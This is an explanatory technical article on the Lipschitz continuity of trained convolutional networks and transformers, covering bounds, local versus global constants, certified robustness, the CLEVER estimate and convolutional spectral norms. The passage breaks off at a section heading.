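# Lipschitz continuity of trained convolutional networks and transformers, and its consequences for reconstruction, robustness and compression

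## What does it mean for a neural network to be Lipschitz continuous?

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. This is stronger than ordinary continuity, which rules out jumps but allows a curve to become as steep as it likes. A neural network is a function that turns, for example, an image into a list of class scores or a passage of text into a score for each possible next word. If the network is Lipschitz continuous, K limits how far those scores can move when the image or text changes a little. This limit can help prove that a slightly altered photograph will keep its label, and it helps engineers who shrink networks work out how far the resulting errors spread. It also bears on whether a network's input can be reconstructed from its output.

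Interest in the Lipschitz continuity of deep networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried by adding a change too small for a person to notice, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They also calculated how much each layer of one such classifier could stretch a change in its input, and suggested penalizing large stretching factors during training.

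### The definition, and what it depends on

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, use the standard definition. A function f on a set of inputs is Lipschitz continuous if some K ≥ 0 satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the set,

where ‖·‖ measures length. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. Any number that provably works is a Lipschitz bound, and a bound can be far larger than the constant.

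For a function of one number, K is an upper limit on the steepness of any line joining two points of the graph. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards −1 and 1, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The square root of |x| has no Lipschitz constant, because the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit near zero. Moving x from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output a hundred times as far, from 0 to 0.01, and moving x from 0 to 0.000001 moves the output a thousand times as far. The function exp(x) has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line either, because its slope grows without limit as x increases, but its Lipschitz constant is about 2.72 between 0 and 1 and about 22,026 between 0 and 10.

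The square root function is not Lipschitz on any interval that includes zero, however short. The exponential is not Lipschitz on the whole real line, but it is on any bounded interval, with a constant that depends heavily on the interval. A Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the set of allowed inputs as well as on the function, and much of the dispute about transformers is over which inputs to allow.

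The constant also depends on how distance is measured. Take the function 3x₁ + 4x₂. In Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares) its constant is 5, which a step in the direction (3, 4) attains. In the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change in any single coordinate, the constant is 7, because raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 7. With many inputs, the two measures can differ greatly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each of them by 0.01 is a step of length 0.01 in the maximum norm and almost 3.9 in Euclidean distance. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) allow one norm for the input and another for the output, which they concede is non-standard in mathematics but find useful for robustness. Euclidean distance is the usual default and is used below unless another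 norm is named.

### From one layer to a whole network

For a function with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian matrix plays the role of the slope. At an input x, its entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. The norm of the Jacobian, the greatest factor by which it stretches any step, is the local Lipschitz constant at x. For a differentiable Lipschitz function on the whole space, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of these norms over all inputs.

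Multiplication by a matrix W has Jacobian W everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W. This norm is the largest singular value of W and the length of the longest output that W can produce from an input of length 1. Adding a fixed vector afterwards (the "bias" of a layer) doesn't change the constant, because the vector cancels in the difference between two outputs.

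Two rules carry such constants from layers to networks. If h has constant A and g has constant B, then applying h and then g gives a function whose constant is at most A × B. The proof is one line:

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ B ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ A B ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their constants, by the triangle inequality. Modern networks have many residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so compute x + φ(x). The identity has constant 1, so x + φ(x) has constant at most 1 plus that of φ. Luo and colleagues combine the rules for sums and compositions to bound the constant of any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add the products. For two residual blocks in a row, where φ has constant a in the first and b in the second, the bound is 1 + a + b + ab, or (1 + a)(1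 + b).

A small network makes the rules concrete. It has two inputs and two layers:

- The first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂.
- The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, then replaces negative numbers by zero. Its slope is 0 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.
- The second layer halves the first number and doubles the second.

Each matrix has spectral norm 2 and the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product bound is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The network's true constant is 1, because it returns max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). The bound is too large because the first layer stretches the direction that the second layer shrinks, which the product leaves out. With a residual connection added, the bound becomes 1 + 4 = 5, while the true constant is 2, because the output is twice the input when the inputs are positive.

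The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is an upper bound on the network's constant, can also grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound above one million. *Parseval Networks* (2017), which proposes a way to make classifiers more robust to adversarial examples, warns that the network's actual constant can grow exponentially with depth too.

### The parts of a convolutional network

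A convolutional network takes an image as grids of numbers, one grid (a "channel") for each colour. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the channels, multiplies the numbers that overlap, and adds the results over all input channels to produce each output channel. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a large matrix, mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated down its rows. The spectral norm of that matrix is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

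Between convolutions, the network applies ReLU to every number. Many designs also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch and has Lipschitz constant 1 when the patches do not overlap. Fully connected layers, which are ordinary matrices, often come last and produce one score per class. Each of these parts has a finite constant on the whole input space, so the network does too, by the composition rule.

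### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work on sequences of vectors. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the whole model as an embedding layer, followed by a stack of hidden layers and then an output layer that scores the possible next tokens.

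Each hidden layer contains a self-attention block, which lets each token's vector depend on the other tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a fixed scaling factor. Softmax exponentiates token i's scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for token i is the weighted average of all the values. In practice, several of these "heads" run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs.

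A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that usually widens it, applies a nonlinearity such as GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and then multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original width. Normalization layers control the size of the vectors. RMSNorm divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, and both usually apply a learned rescaling afterwards. A small number epsilon inside the root keeps the denominator above zero. Residual connections run around the attention block and the MLP. A pre-norm transformer normalizes the input of each block, and a post-norm transformer normalizes the sum after each block.

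| Part | Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, convolution | the spectral norm |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Residual connection around φ | at most 1 plus the constant of φ |
| RMSNorm before its learned rescaling | 1/√epsilon |
| Dot-product self-attention | none on the whole space; finite on any bounded set |

The values for the nonlinearities are from Luo and colleagues, and the last row is from Kim and colleagues. Softmax alone has a finite Lipschitz constant, but attention has none on the whole space because its scores are products of token vectors, so it gets steeper as the vectors get larger.

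### Small changes to a text

Tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be changed slightly, and Lipschitz continuity is a nearly trivial condition when applied to them. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many inputs, so any two distinct inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, and the ratio of output change to input change has a finite maximum. Every function on such a set is Lipschitz continuous. When researchers refer to the Lipschitz constant of a language model, they therefore mean the constant of the part after the embedding lookup, which takes embeddings as input and would accept any vectors.

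A small change to the embedding of "cat" generally produces a vector that belongs to no token, so a guarantee that holds within a small radius in embedding space may cover no other sentence that a person could type. This is less of a problem for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and multiply each patch by a matrix, because pixel values vary almost continuously.

Qiao and colleagues define the sensitivity of a transformer as the greatest change in its output when one token other than the last is replaced. They prove that for a fixed transformer with L layers, unlimited numerical precision and a text of n tokens, the sensitivity is at most C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n. Replacing one token other than the last therefore hardly changes the output if the text is long enough. C depends on the network, so the bound alone is not enough to work out how long the text must be. The proof relies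 on Lipschitz continuity. The hidden vectors of a fixed transformer stay within a bounded region whatever the text, and in that region the layers can enlarge a difference only by a limited factor.

### Finite, small, and provably small

People often confuse three questions about a network: whether its Lipschitz constant is finite, how large the constant is, and how large the best provable bound on it is.

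Whether a network's Lipschitz constant is finite depends on which inputs are allowed. Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz continuous, while *ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025), a paper on editing and shrinking trained models, claims that well-trained transformers are. The two claims don't necessarily conflict. The proof about attention lets token vectors grow without limit, while the main theorem of *ModHiFi*, on how errors spread, assumes that the features inside the network never shrink below some fixed positive size. Whether trained models meet such a restriction has to be tested empirically. A finite constant may still be too large to be useful. For example, the constant of RMSNorm is 1,000 when epsilon is one millionth.

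Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is usually infeasible. Kim and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves it in reasonable time as networks grow. But any two distinct inputs give a lower bound on the constant, which is the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs.

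Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the network's own constant, but for some functions this bound is too large whatever weights the network uses. The function |x| has constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and in the maximum norm the first layer has constant 1 and the final addition has constant 2, so the bound is 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that no ReLU network for |x| gets a smaller bound this way. Published work also sometimes reports an upper bound as the constant itself. Luo and colleagues found earlier work that gave the Lipschitz constant of softmax as 1, which is a valid upper bound but twice the true value.

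The confusion matters because a small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed.

### Two meanings of reconstruction

"Reconstruction" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Kashyap and colleagues use it in the context of compression. They remove parts of a layer, rescale what remains, and measure the layer reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between the layer's old and new outputs on the same data. A Lipschitz bound on the later layers limits how much this error can change the network's final output.

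Input reconstruction means recovering a network's input from its output. In a case Kim and colleagues describe, a residual block computes y = x + f(x), and x can be recovered from y if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The method takes y as the first guess and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − f(guess). For example, if f halves its input and y is 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on. They approach the right answer, 2, and the error halves each time.

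Stable reconstruction of a function's input from its output requires limits on how much the function stretches distances and how much it shrinks them. A function with both limits is called bi-Lipschitz. A limit on stretching alone does not, in general, make the input recoverable. For example, a function that returns the same output for every input has Lipschitz constant 0, the smallest possible, but its input cannot be recovered from its output.

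## How does a network's behaviour near one input relate to its behaviour everywhere?

The local Lipschitz constant at an input can be computed directly from a single Jacobian, while the Lipschitz constant depends on every pair of allowed inputs. Calculus relates the two when the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

### The supremum theorem

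Suppose f has continuous partial derivatives on an open convex set. Its Lipschitz constant K on that set then equals the supremum of its local Lipschitz constants:

K = sup ‖J(x)‖, over all x in the set.

The first half of the proof shows that K is at least as large as any local constant. For a small step from x in the direction that J(x) stretches most, the ratio of output change to input change approaches ‖J(x)‖ as the step shrinks. K is at least as large as every such ratio, so it is also at least ‖J(x)‖.

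To see that K is no larger than the supremum, join x and x′ by a straight segment and add up the changes along it:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt.

At each point of the segment from x to x′, the Jacobian stretches the step x′ − x by at most the supremum of its norm on that segment, so the output changes by at most this supremum times the distance between x and x′. If the output changes a lot relative to that distance, the network must therefore be steep somewhere on the segment.

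ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the theorem needs a small change for ReLU networks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use the Clarke Jacobian, which at a kink is the set of all averages of the Jacobians found arbitrarily close by. For ReLU at zero, this set contains every slope from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds if the supremum is taken over these sets.

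### Why the set must be convex

Published versions of the theorem don't always state the right condition. Luo and colleagues require a convex set. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) requires only an open and connected set, which is not enough because the only paths between two points in such a set may be winding.

Cutting a thin wedge of 0.02 radians, just over one degree, out of a flat ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2 leaves a connected C shape. Let f be the angle travelled around the ring, starting from one side of the cut. Its gradient has norm 1/r at distance r from the centre, which is below 1 everywhere in the ring. But two points that face each other across the cut near the inner edge are only about 0.02 apart, and f differs by about 6.26 between them, so its Lipschitz constant is about 313. The proof fails here because the segment between the two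 points crosses the missing wedge, where f is undefined.

This matters for transformers because RMSNorm and LayerNorm put each token vector on the surface of an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the learned rescaling, as Castin and colleagues describe. Their formulas leave out epsilon, and including it lets very short vectors land inside the ellipsoid. The surface is not convex, since the midpoint of two distinct points on it lies inside the ellipsoid.

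On a sphere, the shortest route along the surface between two points is at most π/2 times as long as the straight line between them, so the true Lipschitz constant is at most about 1.57 times the supremum of the slopes along the surface. The factor can be much larger on a flattened ellipsoid, where points on the top and bottom can be close together in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

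The usual remedy is to work on the solid ball enclosed by the surface. The ball is convex and attention is defined throughout it, so the supremum of the derivative's norm over the ball is a valid Lipschitz bound for the surface too. Castin and colleagues bound attention for tokens confined to such a ball, which is not a restrictive condition here. They also show that the learned rescaling of RMSNorm can be folded into the query, key and value matrices, after which a ball of radius 1 is enough. But the ball includes vectors near its centre, which a normalization layer almost never produces, and if attention is steep there, the bound will be larger than it needs to be in practice.

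### Sampled inputs and global bounds

The first half of the proof does not need convexity. The Jacobian norm at any input is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant over any open set containing that input. The largest norm among any number of sampled inputs also gives only a lower bound for an open set containing them all.

Searching for the largest gradient norm works better than random sampling, but it can also miss the maximum. Luo and colleagues start from an input and repeatedly adjust it to increase the gradient norm, using automatic differentiation as in training. They used this method to check the Lipschitz constants of activation functions, such as 1/4 for the sigmoid. The search is unlikely to go wrong on a function of one variable, but in a network with 150,528 inputs it can stop at a local peak below the maximum.

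The set of all possible pixel values is convex, but the set of natural photographs is not, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure. The largest Jacobian norm over all natural photographs would therefore not give a bound on the change in output between two of them, since the straight line between them passes through images outside the set.

A global bound has the opposite weakness, because it must hold for every input, including arrays of pixels that look like static. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that it can be misleading even for inputs that do occur. They argue that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions would make its global Lipschitz constant large, although most inputs would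 lie far from any of them.

### Linear regions

In a ReLU network each hidden unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write the Jacobian at x as a product

J(x) = W_ℓ D_ℓ(x) W_(ℓ−1) ⋯ D₁(x) W₀,

where the W are the weight matrices and each D(x) is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which units in a layer are on. Only the D matrices depend on x. All inputs with the same on-off pattern share one Jacobian, and the network is a plain linear function plus a constant on that set, which is called a linear region.

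A linear region is convex because linear inequalities define it. So, by the supremum theorem, the local constant at any input inside the region is the exact Lipschitz constant of the whole region. The next region's constant cannot be inferred from it, because at least one unit has switched there and the matrix product may be very different.

In principle one could compute the norm for every activation pattern and take the largest, but two hidden layers of 64 units allow 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The result would also be only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because some patterns don't occur for any input. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The slope would be 2 if both units were on, but no x turns both on.

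A network with one input and two hidden units shows how little a single gradient can tell:

f(x) = 100 · max(0, x − 0.1) − 100 · max(0, x − 0.11).

A network f with one input x can output 0 up to x = 0.1, rise linearly to 1 between 0.1 and 0.11, and stay at 1 afterwards. At x = 0 its gradient and local Lipschitz constant are both zero, but its global Lipschitz constant is 100. If f is the score of class B and class A always scores 0.5, the classifier predicts A at x = 0 and switches to B at x = 0.105.

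The ramp covers 0.5% of the interval from −1 to 1, so a thousand random points will almost certainly hit it. If the ramp were a thousand times narrower and a thousand times steeper, the same number of points would miss it 99.5% of the time. Whenever they missed, the largest sampled gradient would be zero, while the true Lipschitz constant would be 100,000.

### Bounds over a ball

A useful intermediate between a bound at one input and a bound over all inputs is a bound over a ball, meaning every input within a chosen distance of a given one. Papers on robustness often use "local Lipschitz constant" for the constant over such a ball, rather than for the Jacobian norm at its centre. In the example, the constant is 0 over the ball of radius 0.1 around zero and 100 over the ball of radius 0.2.

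Hein and Andriushchenko used such constants to prove that a classifier's answer doesn't change near a given input. Let c be the predicted class and let j be any other class. Their theorem concerns the difference between the two scores, f_c − f_j, because a shift that raises both scores equally does no harm. Pick a radius R and let L_j(R) be the largest gradient norm of that difference over the ball of radius R. The prediction then stays the same within a distance of

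min { R, min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) }.

The proof uses the same integral along the segment. The formula caps the guarantee at R because L_j(R) applies only inside the ball. A larger R raises the cap but may also raise L_j(R), so one chooses the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance. In the ramp example, the scores at zero differ by 0.5. With R = 0.1, the gradient is zero throughout the ball, and the guaranteed distance is 0.1, close to the true 0.105. With R = 0.2, the ball includes the ramp, and the guaranteed distance drops to 0.5/100 = 0.005, the same as the global constant gives.

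The hard part is finding L_j(R), or an upper bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. If a unit computes the dot product of the input with a weight vector u, then over the ball this product differs from its value at the centre by at most R times the length of u. The unit's slope therefore lies between two known values, and using the worse one in each term of the gradient gives a bound. In their experiments these bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones. They note that with more layers, almost every path through the network needs separate treatment, and the amount of computation grows quickly.

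Shi and colleagues handle deeper networks by bounding whole layers with linear functions. Their method measures distance in the maximum norm and has three steps:

1. It computes a range for the input of every ReLU over the ball. A unit whose range is entirely positive or negative has a fixed slope of 1 or 0. Any other unit is unstable, with a slope somewhere from 0 to 1.
2. It works backwards through the product of matrices, keeping an upper and a lower limit on each entry of the Jacobian. At an unstable unit, it must bound an uncertain entry times an uncertain slope.
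3. It bounds the norm of the resulting matrix, which in the maximum norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row.

The second step determines how tight the result is. Suppose an entry J lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and is multiplied by the slope of an unstable unit. An earlier method, RecurJac, bounds the product between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues instead bound it between two sloping lines, 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which halves the gap between the bounds, and they prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. If time allows, the method also splits the problem at an unstable unit into one case with the unit on and one with it off, bounds each, and keeps the larger bound.

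They tried the method on a small network with three layers, 64 units per hidden layer and 16 inputs, and compared it with an exact but slow solver:

| Radius of the ball | Exact constant | Bound without splitting | Bound with splitting | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 33.02 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 33.02 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 seconds | 17.45 | 16.30 | 33.02 |
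| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 seconds | 40.34 | 32.70 | 33.02 |

For small balls the bound is nearly exact and less than half the product bound. At radius 0.2 the bound with splitting is only just below the product bound, and the bound without splitting is above it. The true constant may have risen between radii 0.1 and 0.2, or the growing number of unstable units may have made the bound loose. The table doesn't show which, because the exact solver ran out of time. Either way, a bound computed over a neighbourhood isn't guaranteed to be smaller than a global one.

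Shi and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks of up to six layers, but say that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult and that the bounds may become much looser in Euclidean distance.

Bounding the Jacobian over a region can also show whether an output always rises with an input. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one attribute over its whole range, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the derivative stayed positive throughout. They could prove that the predicted confidence in a high income always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of the people, with age for 40, and with capital gains for 5. The gradient at a person's actual data would show only whether a small change raises or lowers that confidence.

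### Estimating the constant by sampling: CLEVER

Proven bounds over a ball are costly for large networks, so some researchers estimate the constant instead. The best-known estimate is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. For an image x, its predicted class c and another class j, the calculation runs as follows:

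1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around x, compute the gradient of f_c − f_j at each, and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a family of distributions with a finite upper end, and the fitted upper end serves as the estimate of the constant over the ball.
4. Divide the gap between the two scores by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

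The third step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the maximum of many independent samples has a limiting distribution, it belongs to one of three families, and the reverse Weibull family suits quantities with an upper limit. The estimated upper limit can be higher than every sampled value, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the constant, and it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound either. Weng and colleagues' test did not reject the fit for nearly all images, but it used only the sampled maxima, so it could not detect a steep region too small for the sampling to hit.

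Weng and colleagues tested the scores with attacks that search for the smallest change that makes the network answer j. The distance at which an attack succeeds is an upper limit on the true smallest distance, so a score that works as a lower limit should be smaller. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with j chosen at random, the average score was 0.299 and the average attack distance was 0.647, both in Euclidean distance. For Inception-v3, another classifier, the score exceeded the attack distance for up to 25% of images, depending on the choice of j. The score overstated the network's robustness for those images, but Weng and colleagues found that the excess was fairly small.

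They also tried an older estimate based on the slopes between pairs of sampled points, but it did far worse. On a small network for handwritten digits, it put the average safe distance at about 9.9, although attacks succeeded at about 2.4. It did worse because, as the integral in the supremum theorem shows, the slope between two points is an average over the line that joins them, and a random line rarely runs in the steepest direction.

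Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER can fail in the same way as attacks do, through gradient masking. This is anything that makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each pixel value to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the network's output but makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. Every gradient CLEVER samples is then zero, so it rates the network as highly robust.

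CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase function isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz continuous and can be narrow enough that sampling is arbitrarily unlikely to hit one. For 512,000 samples of an image with 150,528 values to miss them, the ramps would have to be so narrow that ordinary 32-bit numbers would turn most of them back into jumps. Goodfellow's other objection still applies, since rounding on computers turns every non-constant function into a staircase of tiny steps and can make a saturated unit's gradient exactly zero. He cautioned that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so in these cases the user sees a good score and no warning.

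Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the method is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. It uses the class scores before the final softmax, so softmax saturation doesn't affect it, and its random sampling is likely to escape small regions where gradients vanish. For a staircase or a similar input layer, they run the layer as usual but treat it as the identity when they compute gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with two input layers, one that rounded colours from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. With the second most likely class as j, the corrected CLEVER score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so neither layer made the network appear more robust.

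The reply answers the staircase example, at least when the user knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who finds and removes the cause of the missing gradients may get reasonable estimates. His wider point still holds, because a network can also have a narrow, steep ramp in its ordinary weights, as in the example with two hidden units, with no layer to replace. CLEVER is useful for comparing networks and for spotting attacks that are weaker than they should be, but it can't certify that a prediction is safe.

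The same reply contains a variant for smooth networks, such as those using tanh, which makes better use of the gradient at the input. If the gap between two scores is γ, its gradient at x has norm b, and its curvature over the ball is at most a, then after a step of length r the gap is at least γ − br − ar²/2. With γ = 0.5, b = 0 and a = 100, the prediction is safe up to a distance of 0.1, so a zero gradient is informative when the curvature is also bounded. Weng and colleagues estimated the curvature by sampling too, so this score is not a guarantee either. The variant does not help with ReLU networks, because their curvature is zero inside every linear region and undefined at the borders, where all the change in slope occurs.

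## How is the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional network bounded, and how loose are the bounds?

Each layer of a convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the network does too, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. This bound can be more than a thousand times larger than the network's true constant, and the methods that give much tighter bounds work only on small networks.

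### Convolutional layers

In Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional layer is the spectral norm of its matrix. A layer that maps 64 channels of 224 by 224 numbers to 64 channels of the same size has a matrix with about 3.2 million rows and as many columns. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) notes that hardware limits make it infeasible to compute all the singular values of such matrices directly.

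The Fourier transform gives the singular values of a convolution without building its large matrix. If the layer has one channel and the image wraps around, so that a filter running off the right edge continues on the left, the convolution multiplies a wave of a given frequency by a number. These numbers are the Fourier coefficients of the filter, and *On the dynamics of convolutional recurrent neural networks near their critical point* (2024) shows that they are the eigenvalues of the convolution matrix. Their absolute values are the matrix's singular values.

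For example, the filter (1, −1) subtracts from each number its right-hand neighbour. On a ring of four numbers, it turns a constant signal into zeros and the signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into 2, −2, 2, −2. It stretches the remaining waves, which repeat every four steps, by √2. The singular values are therefore 2, √2, √2 and 0, and the largest, 2, is the Lipschitz constant.

With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single number, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The singular values of all these matrices together make up the singular values of the layer. The example with 64 channels has 50,176 matrices of size 64 by 64. For a fixed number of channels, the number of operations needed to find N singular values this way grows as N log N.

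Reshaping the filter weights into a matrix with one row per output channel and taking its spectral norm is a shortcut that can underestimate the layer's Lipschitz constant. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) distinguishes this reshaped matrix, which acts on one window of the image, from the large matrix, which acts on the whole image. For the filter (1, −1), the reshaped matrix has norm √2 and the large matrix has norm 2. For a 3 by 3 filter of ones, the norms are 3 and 9. With a k by k filter, each input number appears in up to k² windows, so the layer's constant can be up to k times the reshaped norm. A product of reshaped norms is therefore not a Lipschitz bound unless each norm is multiplied by k.

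Most networks pad images with zeros instead of wrapping them around. In the example with four numbers, this lowers the constant from 2 to about 1.88. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes an algorithm that adjusts the singular values of the wrapped-around layer to correct for the difference. Applying the Fourier method to a slightly larger image always gives a valid upper bound for the padded layer.

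Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate a layer's spectral norm with the power method, which works with any padding. The method starts from a random image v, then repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's matrix, and rescales it to length 1, so that v soon lines up with the direction that M stretches most. They never write out M, because standard deep learning software can compute MᵀMv as the gradient of half the squared length of Mv. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small to be an upper bound. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, uses the pattern of repeated weights to derive an upper bound that he describes as tight and easy to compute.

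### Pooling, batch normalization and residual blocks

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) notes that average pooling, which replaces each window of the image with its mean, is a special case of convolution. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 for non-overlapping 2 by 2 windows and 1/7 for the mean of a 7 by 7 grid.

Scaman and Virmaux list max-pooling with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In Euclidean distance this is true only if the windows don't overlap. With 3 by 3 windows placed two steps apart, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows at once. A change in that pixel then changes four outputs by the same amount, so the constant is 2. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has three such layers, so a bound that counts each as 1 may be too small by a factor of up to 8. In the maximum norm the constant is 1 whether or not the windows overlap.

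During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number. After training, the mean μ and variance σ² are fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these factors across channels. A transformer's normalization layers still divide by the size of the current input after training.

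Batch normalization multiplies a channel by a large factor when the channel's variance is small, but the convolution before it often has small weights for that channel. Suppose a convolution multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.01, and batch normalization then multiplies them by 1 and 100. The product of the two Lipschitz constants is 100, but the combined operation leaves both channels unchanged, so its constant is 1. It is therefore better to merge each batch normalization with the convolution before it and compute the norm of the result.

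*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that the rules for sums and compositions give the bound ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖ for a residual block that computes Hx + Gφ(Wx), where φ is ReLU. This bound can be loose even for a single block. The function x − max(0, x) equals min(0, x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the bound is 2. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so even if the shortcut and the other branch each had constant 1 in every block, the bounds for the blocks would multiply to 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

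### The product bound and alignment

The product bound, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the trivial bound, can be positive even for a network that ignores its input. Let the first layer have weights (1, 1), which copy x into two ReLU units, and let the second have weights (1, −1), which subtract one unit from the other:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) = 0.

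Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The first layer's output always lies in the direction (1, 1). The second layer stretches vectors in the direction (1, −1) most and maps those in the direction (1, 1) to zero.

A weight matrix generally stretches one input direction, its first right singular vector, more than any other, and maps it to the direction of its first left singular vector. The product bound is exact only if each layer's first left singular vector, after ReLU, matches the direction of the next layer's first right singular vector.

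ReLU can improve a poor match between the directions that consecutive layers stretch most. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, because the products of their coordinates are positive about as often as negative and cancel out. If ReLU switches off the units with negative products, only the positive ones remain. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the overlap then tends to 1/π, about 0.32, as the dimension grows. If every layer stretched one direction far more than all others, and these directions were random, each ReLU layer would cut the achievable stretch by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices and four ReLU layers between them, the product bound would be about 97 times too large. The bound is tighter when a layer stretches many directions almost equally, because one of them is likely to match the next layer well. The directions in a trained network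 are also not random, since training changes them.

Biases also affect the Lipschitz constant. If the second unit in the example has a bias of −1, the network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The weights are the same, but the constant is now 1. A valid method that uses only the weights must therefore give at least 1 for both versions. SeqLip, the semidefinite program and the polynomial method described below all give exactly 1.

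### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

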